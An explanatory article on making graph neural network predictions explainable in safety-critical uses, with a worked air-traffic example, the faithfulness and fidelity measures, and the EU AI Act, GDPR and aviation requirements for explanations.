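# Explaining graph neural network decisions to people in safety-critical uses

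## What a graph neural network computes and what counts as explaining it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of things, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a sector of airspace, the nodes can be aircraft, with an edge between any two that fly close together. In a power grid, they can be substations, with transmission lines as edges, and in a molecule they are atoms, with chemical bonds as edges. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. Edges can have features too, such as the distance between two aircraft. The network uses the graph and its features to predict something about one node, such as whether a substation will overload, about a pair of nodes, such as whether a drug binds to a protein, or about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is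 toxic.

A GNN's prediction is a number computed from many other, unlabeled numbers, and a person who must act on it cannot tell from the number alone whether to trust how it was computed. Explaining a GNN means telling that person truthfully, in terms they understand, what in the input and the computation produced the output.

### Message passing

The vast majority of GNNs work by message passing, as Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024) note in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*. In one round of message passing, every node combines its neighbours' numbers with its own. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put the procedure into a general form that covered at least eight earlier models. Write $h_v$ for the list of numbers that the network holds for node $v$ before a round, and $h'_v$ for the list that it holds afterwards. The round then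 has two steps:

$$r_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})$$

$$h'_v = U(h_v, r_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The message function $M$ produces one message per neighbour, $r_v$ is the sum of these messages, and the update function $U$ combines $r_v$ with the node's own numbers. Each round may have its own $M$ and $U$, and training sets the weights inside both. Within a round, the same functions are applied to every node, so one trained network can run on graphs of any size. A mean or a maximum can replace the sum, because neither depends on the order of the neighbours.

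Networks differ in how they define the two functions. A graph convolutional network, a common type, computes each node's new vector by taking a weighted sum of the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplying the sum by a learned matrix and applying a nonlinear function (formula in Khan, Ke and Wu, 2025, *Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning*). The weights in the sum depend only on how many neighbours each node has.

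An invented case is small enough to do by hand. Four aircraft, A, B, C and D, are in a sector. A, B and C are all close to one another, and D is close only to C. Each aircraft has two features. The first is 1 if the aircraft is climbing or descending and 0 if it is flying level. The second is 1 if it will leave the sector within five minutes and 0 otherwise. The message from a neighbour is simply that neighbour's features. The update rule has two parts:

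- new first number = own first number + first number received
- new second number = first number received − second number received, or 0 if that is negative

| Aircraft | Own features | Neighbours | Sum received | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B, C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0) | A, C | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | A, B, D | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| D | (1, 1) | C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

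For example, C's neighbours contribute (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to (2, 1). C's new first number is 0 + 2 = 2, and its new second number is 2 − 1 = 1.

The eight values in the last column are activations. An activation is the value that a hidden unit takes for one input, and a GNN has one for each node and each channel at every layer. A channel is one coordinate of the hidden vector, and this network has two. The first counts the aircraft that are changing level among a given aircraft and its neighbours, and the second is positive only where more neighbours are changing level than are about to leave. Both channels have a plain meaning because someone chose the weights to give them one. In a trained network, nobody specifies what a channel stands for, and one channel may partly encode several features at once (superposition). The number of activations also grows quickly. A graph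 of 100 nodes, run through three layers of 64 channels, produces 19,200 activations for a single prediction.

### From node vectors to one decision

Suppose the network predicts whether the sector will soon be too busy for one controller. To make one prediction for the whole sector, it has to pool the node vectors into one. The simplest way is to add them up, which here gives (5, 1). A final layer turns the pooled vector into a score, say 0.46 × 5 + 0.74 × 1 − 0.85 = 2.19. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−score) then turns the score into a probability of 0.90 that the sector will be too busy.

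Pooling discards the record of where each contribution came from, so (5, 1) does not show which aircraft mattered. This network is small enough that one can still trace the 5 back to individual aircraft. A's change of level counts three times, once at A and once at each of its two neighbours, while D's counts twice. If the designer had used the mean instead of the sum, the pooled vector would be (1.25, 0.25), and the number of aircraft alone would no longer push the score up.

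A second round of message passing would make each node's vector depend on nodes farther away. A and D are not neighbours, so after one round A's vector is the same whether D is climbing or level. But C's vector depends on D's state, and A receives C's vector in the second round. Under the same update rule, A's first number after two rounds is 4 if D is climbing and 3 if D is level. In general, as Tanis and colleagues put it, K rounds summarise a node's K-hop neighbourhood, which is everything within K steps along the edges.

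This means that anything more than K steps from a node had no influence on the prediction about that node and cannot belong in a true explanation of it. Even so, many nodes can remain. If every node has four neighbours, three rounds can bring in 4 + 12 + 36 = 52 other nodes, too many to list for a busy controller. According to Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, most successful models stop at two to four layers, partly because further rounds make all the node vectors alike and partly because signals from distant nodes get lost when so much must fit into a vector of fixed size. A node within K steps can therefore still have almost no effect on the prediction.

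Message passing also cannot distinguish some graphs, however many rounds it runs. Bahi gives the standard example of two separate triangles and a single ring of six nodes. If all the nodes have identical features, a standard message-passing network produces the same output for both graphs, because every node in either one has two neighbours with the same features as its own. Explaining that output by pointing to a triangle would therefore be wrong, even if the triangle is obvious in a drawing of the graph.

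### One decision or the whole model

Most explanation methods for GNNs return an explanatory subgraph, which is the set of nodes, edges and features that the method marks as responsible for a decision. *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Sun, Li and Dong, 2025) defines it as the subgraph that shares the most information with the model's output, subject to a cap on its number of nodes. Without the cap, the entire graph would always qualify. In the sector example, a method might mark A, C and D along with the two edges that join them.

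That is an explanation of one decision, which researchers also call an instance-level or local explanation. A model-level or global explanation describes how the network behaves across most inputs. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) draws this distinction. A global explanation of the sector network might be that the predicted workload rises when several aircraft around a common neighbour change level together. Neither kind can replace the other, because a rule that holds for most sectors may not be what drove a particular output, and explanations of single cases, however many and however good, may not cover a case that later goes wrong.

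A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the decision, rather than a cause of the decision. In the example, if A and D had both been flying level, the output would have been 0.30. Levelling only one of them would not have changed the decision, because the output would have stayed above one half (0.52 with A level, 0.63 with D level).

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a trained model, whereas a self-explaining model outputs its explanation together with its prediction.

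### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the controller receives the 0.90 with the explanation "A and D are on converging headings." This is false as an explanation of the network's output, because the network has no headings among its inputs. Most controllers would still accept it, since converging headings are an excellent reason for a sector to be busy. A true explanation would be "A's change of level counted three times because A has two neighbours, and D's counted twice because D has one," but a controller would find that a strange way to measure workload.

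The first sentence is plausible but not faithful, while the second is faithful but not very plausible. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and argue that blurring it is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. That may be worse than no explanation, because it removes the judge's reason to be careful.

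Their paper is an opinion piece about language processing, but its argument does not depend on the kind of input. The argument implies that people cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Experts who rate an explanation as good are therefore rating its plausibility.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without showing how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Such a system might be useful to an operator, but it would provide no evidence about the model's reasoning.

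Plausibility also depends on what the reader already knows and believes, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses. Some researchers judge plausibility against a fixed answer instead of a reader. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) measures it as agreement with a known pattern in the data, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is what random marking would get. On one dataset, the widely used method GNNExplainer scored 0.72 and another method, Integrated Gradients, scored only 0.22. Integrated Gradients may have failed, or the network may have relied on something other than the known pattern, in which case a faithful explanation should score low.

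Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it always leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, researchers still don't agree on how to answer this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

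### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

For GNNs the usual tests delete parts of the graph and run the network again. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) sets out two measures, and *Zorro* (2021) states them compactly. Let $h(X)$ be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class on the full input $X$, and let $S$ be the explanatory subgraph. Then

$$\text{Fidelity+} = h(X) - h(X \setminus S)$$

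$$\text{Fidelity−} = h(X) - h(S)$$

Fidelity+ is the drop in the prediction when $S$ is removed. A large drop means the prediction depended on $S$. Fidelity− is the drop when only $S$ is kept, and a small drop means $S$ was enough by itself.

In the sector example, let $S$ consist of A, C and D. Removing them leaves only B, flying level with no neighbours, and the output falls from 0.90 to 0.30. With A, C and D alone, the pooled vector is (4, 1) and the output is 0.85. So Fidelity+ is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and Fidelity− is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. No subgraph could have a Fidelity+ above 0.60 here, because this network never outputs less than 0.30.

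A controller glancing at the screen might instead have picked the tight cluster of A, B and C. Removing that cluster lowers the output to 0.40, a Fidelity+ of 0.50, and keeping only that cluster gives 0.78, a Fidelity− of 0.12. By both measures, this more eye-catching explanation is less faithful than the other, though not by much.

Judging an explanation takes both Fidelity− and Fidelity+. Suppose a network outputs "yes" whenever a graph has at least one edge, and its input is a triangle. Any single edge is enough for a "yes", so as an explanation it has perfect Fidelity−. But its Fidelity+ is zero, because removing it leaves two other edges and the output does not change. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves more generally that the smallest subgraph that guarantees a prediction is often not a faithful explanation, because a faithful one has to show all the possible causes.

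Papers define these measures differently. Some compare predicted labels rather than probabilities, so each measure is 0 or 1 for a single graph. *Zorro* gives both versions, and *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) uses labels. Sun and colleagues define the two symbols in another way. The table applies each convention to the same explanation (A, C and D), with a cut-off of 0.5 for the label.

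| Convention | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, as in *Zorro* | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Labels, as in *Zorro* | 1 (the label changes) | 0 (the label stays) |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

The last row is easy to misread because Sun and colleagues write Fid− for what most others call Fidelity+, and say that lower values are better. Taken literally, that rule would count the 0.60 against the explanation. A fidelity score is therefore nearly meaningless without its formula. Even with the formula, removing parts of a graph can leave one unlike any in the training data, so the score works best for comparing explanations tested with the same deletions, which is how *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses it.

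### Safety-critical uses and who needs an explanation

A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can contribute to someone's death or injury. Some authors use the term more loosely. Sun and colleagues apply it to decisions that affect human lives and the well-being of society, and their main example is money laundering. Under either definition, the term describes how a network is used, not the network itself. A family can use a weather model to plan a picnic, and a forecaster can use the same model to decide whether to issue a hurricane warning.

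Weather forecasting also provides a clear case of a GNN in operation. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System. According to Shi (2026), the system builds on Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a GNN that forecasts on a mesh covering the globe. It complements conventional physics-based forecasting. NOAA says its new set of AI models has improved guidance on tropical cyclone tracks.

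The other examples are mostly research. In aviation, *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a GNN to predict how many clearances a controller will issue in a given situation, then removes parts of the input to work out how much of that demand each aircraft causes. In power grids, *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) trains GNN controllers, but only on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. In medicine, researchers classify disease from graphs of brain regions, but Bahi reports that small patient groups and differences between scanners keep the results from carrying over to new hospitals. Bahi counts molecular property prediction among the settled areas with deployed systems, but there the model typically ranks candidates for later testing. In Bahi's qualitative judgement, the gap between benchmark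 results and deployed systems is widest where the stakes are highest, such as in healthcare and safety-critical power systems.

Different people need explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find faults, especially predictions that are right for the wrong reason, so the explanation must be faithful to the model but can be highly technical. In *GNN Explainers 2.0*, Khan, Ke and colleagues call for explanations that let data scientists follow an input through the layers to where an error arises.

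An operator, such as a controller, a grid engineer or a doctor, has to decide whether to act on a single prediction, perhaps within seconds. They need a short explanation of that case in the terms of their own work, rather than a list of channels, so that they can compare it with information the model lacks. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can harm operators most directly, because they act on it before anyone has had time to check it.

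The affected person may be a patient, a passenger or someone whose home has lost power. They rarely choose the model and often learn of it only afterwards. They usually want to know why this happened to them and what would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation answers the second question directly.

An investigator reconstructing an accident needs an explanation that applies to the exact input and model version in use at the time. Recomputing the explanation must also give the same result. How convincing the operator found it is a separate question, though it may be important in an inquiry.

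A regulator usually has to decide about a whole class of uses before any accident has happened, so a good explanation of one prediction is of little help. The regulator needs to know how the model behaves across the conditions in which it will be used, and how often its explanations are faithful, including when the prediction is wrong.

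## What general law and standards require of an explanation

Two general European Union (EU) laws determine much of what an organisation there must explain about a GNN's output. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data others process. Neither law has rules specific to GNNs, so engineers have to work out what the general wording means for nodes, edges and neighbours.

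The AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, such as a grid company or a hospital, uses the system in its work. Articles 13 and 14 set out what a provider must give the deployer and its staff, while Article 86 gives a right to people affected by the deployer's decisions. The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86* pages have the current wording, including the amendments of July 2026.

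### Which systems the AI Act covers

Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act and needs an independent assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its use can be listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and, in point 2, safety components for running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

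How the Act applies to a power-grid GNN therefore depends heavily on whether the GNN is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and redefined the term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law), tools meant solely for optimisation, convenience or user assistance have no safety purpose. Such a tool could still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property.

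*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the power-grid examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines. A system is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures, but not if it forecasts demand to optimise the grid and separate systems handle safety. Two GNNs with the same architecture and the same grid as input can therefore be classified differently. Two copies of one GNN can also be classified differently if only one of their operators has the official status of "critical entity" under a separate directive, because this category covers only such operators. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

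The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. Researchers who train a grid controller only in simulation therefore do not have to provide instructions for use, but a company that sold the same controller for a live grid might have to.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to machinery and the other products in Section B of Annex I. Civil aviation has its own legislation, which must take the Act's requirements into account. For medical devices and other products in Section A, the Commission can limit particular requirements where the product law already protects people at least as well.

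### Information for deployers: Article 13

Article 13 consists of a general rule and a list. Under the general rule, a provider must design a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The list of what they must contain includes:

- the system's purpose, its level of accuracy with the metrics behind it, and any circumstances that could change that level
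- foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output
- "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output
- the measures for human oversight, including technical aids to interpretation
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs

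Suppose a GNN gives every substation a probability of overloading within ten minutes, and the screen highlights the lines that an explanation method has marked. The instructions would have to explain to the grid company what the probability refers to and how accurate the warnings were in testing. They would have to list conditions that make the system less accurate, such as a day when so many lines are out for maintenance that the graph no longer resembles the training data. They would also have to explain the highlighting to engineers.

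Under Article 13's general rule, if engineers can't interpret a bare probability well enough to use it appropriately, the provider has to give them something more. The Act requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so what they need will vary, and for some uses a well-tested probability with accurate error rates might be enough. Article 13 also requires providers to report, "where applicable", on a system's ability to explain its outputs. On a narrow reading of those words, a provider whose system cannot explain its outputs has nothing to report and still complies with that requirement.

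The requirement that instructions be "correct" may be more demanding. If the instructions state that the highlighted lines caused the warning, but removing those lines from the input barely changes the probability, the instructions look incorrect. A provider could avoid the problem by making a weaker claim about the highlighting or by testing it first.

The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to the general rule and to several points on the list. It presents them as a way to comply, but the Act does not prescribe them.

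### Human oversight: Article 14

Article 14 concerns the people who watch over a system while it is running. The provider must design the system so that they can oversee it effectively. It can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must then give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

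- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

The duty about correct interpretation comes closest to requiring an explanation, but it concerns the output, not the computation behind it. An engineer who reads a score of 0.90 as "about nine in ten warnings like this turn out to be right" may have interpreted it correctly without knowing which lines influenced the score.

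Being able to override an output is little use, though, to someone who cannot tell when it is wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a huge load at one substation, and the GNN predicts an overload at a neighbouring one. If an explanation shows that the prediction depended mainly on the first substation, an engineer who knows about the faulty sensor can dismiss the warning. The predicted probability alone would not let the engineer do this. So for a network with many unreliable inputs, there is a good argument that effective oversight requires some explanation of each output, even though Article 14 does not say so explicitly.

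A convincing explanation can increase automation bias by making people less careful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge, so adding one to the screen could make oversight worse. A provider that relies on explanations to satisfy Article 14 needs to know whether engineers who see them catch more of the wrong warnings, and only a test with users can show that.

### An affected person's right: Article 86

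Article 86 of the EU AI Act allows a person to demand from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only if the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

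The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. The law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains that this exception applies to decisions that rely on safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. For example, a grid company acting on a GNN's warning might cut power to one district to prevent a wider blackout, and a resident who depends on a ventilator at home might end up in hospital as a result. Despite the clear harm to their health, the resident would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

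*Recital 171*, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, covers this right but gives no reason for the exception. Legislators may have thought that such systems mostly control equipment and are seldom used to make decisions about individuals, or they may have worried that a detailed account of a grid's weak points would help an attacker.

The grid company's engineers lose nothing through this exception, because Article 86 is for people affected by decisions, and engineers usually make them. Articles 13 and 14 cover what the engineers need, and both still apply in full to infrastructure systems.

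Many other safety-critical GNNs would fall outside Article 86 too. The article covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover a medical device that is high-risk solely because of product law. It would cover a GNN that ranks patients in an emergency department, because Annex III includes emergency triage. A hospital might then have to tell a patient that the GNN scored her as low priority, that a nurse accepted the score, and that her recorded age and heart rate counted most. According to the recital, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so it would need to be specific enough for the patient to notice, say, that the recorded heart rate was someone else's.

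The Commission's original proposal did not include the right to an explanation now in Article 86. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to limit mistaken decisions. Its author questions how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR but argues that it can still be useful. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

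### When the AI Act's duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 now apply to Annex III systems, often called stand-alone systems, from 2 December 2027, and to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

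Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it belongs to a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. In practice it probably binds almost nobody yet, because every high-risk system in use today was on the market or in service before the postponed date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers such systems only if their design changes significantly from that date on.

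Article 111 could also keep older systems outside Articles 13 and 14 for years. If a private grid company puts a GNN into service in November 2027, neither article will apply until the system's design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so once one unit has lawfully reached the market, later units of the same design are exempt too. Whether retraining the network after the grid has changed counts as a significant change will probably depend on the case. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

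### The GDPR and case C-203/22

The GDPR already applies, regardless of a system's risk class. Its Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted those words in case C-203/22 in February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given some socio-demographic data equal weight, but did not explain how it had arrived at her score. According to the judgment, published by the law library BAILII, the information she received even showed that her credit standing was very good.

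An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. The expert listed the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that she could check the firm's account. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice how much disclosure the GDPR requires.

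*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the court's ruling on what an explanation must include. The organisation responsible for the data must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A counterfactual explanation could be appropriate, since it shows how far different data would have led to a different result.

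For a GNN, the important word in the ruling is "actually". If a hospital told a patient that her age had determined her score, when the network had mostly used her ward, it would not have described the procedure actually applied, however reasonable the explanation sounded. The ruling therefore comes close to requiring faithfulness, although it sets no test for it. It also implies that a printout of weights or activations would not be enough, since few patients could understand it.

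A GNN's prediction about one person can depend on data about others. If the nodes are patients and the edges join those who shared a room, a true explanation of one patient's infection risk may be that the person in the next bed tested positive. If an organisation believes an explanation contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, the Court of Justice requires it to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The patient may therefore get a less complete explanation than the authority or court does.

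The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, though the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the Court of Justice reads this broadly. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court held that an automated credit score was itself such a decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a medical risk score might qualify if doctors nearly always follow it, but probably not if they weigh it against other evidence. The GDPR also applies only to personal data, so it does not usually cover forecasts of a substation's load or a molecule's toxicity.

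### Standards and voluntary guidance

EU law often leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard that defines sufficient transparency or oversight.

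Other documents go into more detail about explanations but have no such legal effect. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international technical specification, describes what developers, users, policymakers and others may want from an explanation, and the approaches that can provide it. It helps a team match a method to an audience but does not set a minimum standard that an explanation must meet.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Its principles are that a system should:

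- provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes
- make them understandable to the people they are meant for
- describe correctly how it arrived at the output
- operate only in conditions for which it was designed and when it is confident enough in its output

NIST's third principle, explanation accuracy, is close to faithfulness, and NIST keeps it separate from the accuracy of the output. In the air traffic example, the sentence about converging headings would fail this principle. NIST noted that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Under the fourth principle, a GNN used on a changing grid should warn its users when the grid no longer resembles the ones it was trained on.

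The IEEE 7001 standard grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5, separately for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a low level requires little more than documentation. Higher levels require the system to explain on request what it has just done, or what it would do in a hypothetical situation. An operator could use these levels to write a precise specification, but they mostly grade which information people can get rather than how accurately it describes the network.

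All three documents are voluntary. They become binding only if someone with authority, such as a regulator or a buyer drafting a contract, requires compliance.

### Activations, methods and measured faithfulness

Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not require access to activations, a particular explanation method or a measured level of faithfulness. The metrics that Article 13 calls for measure the accuracy of the system, not the accuracy of its explanations. The GDPR ruling requires a true account but no particular way of measuring its truth. The voluntary documents are not binding by themselves.

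Inspectors can have more access to a system than users do. Where the assessment procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act applies, a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses systems) can obtain the trained model and its parameters if other ways of checking the system prove insufficient. The body could then compute every activation for a given input itself.

There are good reasons not to write a minimum faithfulness score into law yet. Researchers still define Fidelity+ in conflicting ways, so a legal minimum of 0.5 would mean little without a standard test. But if the law sets no minimum, a provider can choose a lenient test, or none, and still argue that its explanations are good enough. Before choosing an explanation method, a careful provider would decide who will read the explanation, what they must be able to do with it, and which test results would show it to be false.

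The table pairs each duty or recommendation with evidence that could support it. This evidence is suggested, not legally required, except for the instructions and accuracy metrics in Article 13.

| Duty or recommendation | Addressee | Audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13: make output interpretable and supply correct instructions | Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use, accuracy metrics, tests of any explanation that the instructions describe |
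| AI Act, Article 14: make effective oversight possible | Provider, and deployer for the measures left to it | Staff who oversee the system, such as grid engineers | Trials in which staff try to spot and override wrong outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | Affected person, except where the system is an infrastructure safety component | Record of the input, the output, what staff did with it and the explanation given |
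| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): describe the procedure and principles actually applied | Organisation responsible for the data | Person whom the decision concerns | List of the data used, counterfactuals checked by running the model again |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254: match the approach to what each group needs | Anyone who adopts it | Developers, users, policymakers and others | Written reasons for choosing a method |
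| NIST's four principles: give understandable and accurate reasons, and respect the system's limits | Anyone who adopts them | Whoever receives the explanation | Comprehension tests, faithfulness tests, tests on unfamiliar inputs |
| IEEE 7001: reach a chosen level of transparency | Anyone who adopts it | Users, public, certifiers, investigators, lawyers | Assessment against the chosen level for each group |

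## What particular safety-critical sectors require

A sector regulator usually knows who will use a system and how much time they have, so it can be more specific about explanations than general law. Aviation has the most detailed guidance, though it is not yet binding. Chemicals regulators agreed in 2004 that a model should come with an explanation where possible. Power-grid regulators do not appear to require an explanation.

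### Aviation: explanations for engineers and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which lists objectives that an applicant (a company seeking approval) should expect to meet. EASA calls these a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but applicants can already use them to prepare. They have little other guidance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation still has no certification process for AI-based systems.

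The paper treats explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators separately from explanations for pilots and controllers. Section 3.2 covers the first three, who need a detailed view of how the model works. Under objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03, the applicant lists these people and their expertise, works out what each group needs explained, and documents the methods for explaining it. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour.

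A method can explain the whole model or a single output. For whole models, EASA's examples include finding the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. For single outputs, they include pictures of activations and saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that most affected the result. EASA says these examples are only illustrative and apply mainly to computer vision. It gives none for graphs, so a company with an air traffic GNN would have to choose and justify a method itself.

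Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 are about knowing when to distrust the model. The system should give a confidence level for each output. It should also check that its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, that its outputs stay within set performance limits, and that the confidence level is high enough. The results of these checks should be recorded.

Checking the inputs is harder for a GNN than for a model that reads a fixed list of sensors. EASA wants the check to cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. In the air traffic example, every aircraft could have an ordinary altitude and speed while 15 of them crowd around a single aircraft, an arrangement that never occurred in training. A monitor that checked only each aircraft's features would miss this, so it would also have to track properties of the graph, such as how many neighbours each aircraft has.

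Finally, EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data people need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA describes three uses for the recordings: the operator's safety monitoring, the applicant's continuing assessment of the product, and official accident investigations. For an investigation, the data must be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with its user. An airborne system needs to store this data in memory that can survive a crash.

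For a GNN, the input is the whole graph. If the recorder stored only aircraft positions, an investigator would also need the exact rule that decided which aircraft counted as neighbours. EASA does not ask for recordings of activations, which investigators can usually recompute. It is safest, though, to record the explanation the controller saw on screen, because it was part of the interaction and some explanation methods give slightly different results each time.

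### Aviation: explanations for pilots and controllers

Section 4.1 of the Concept Paper covers operational explainability, meaning explanations for the people who use the system in their work.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out what explanation each task-related output needs |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant enough for the user to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
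| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations become available |
| EXP-16 | Let users ask for an explanation or for more detail |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid |

EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include the goal of the action, the context in which the system was trained, the weight of each factor, the parts of the situation that the system analysed, any trade-offs it made, and its data sources. No controller could read all of that during a busy shift. In the sector example, the screen might show only "Sector likely to be too busy. Main factors: A and D changing level near C." The controller could then open a second screen to see the weight of each aircraft and the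 age of the radar data.

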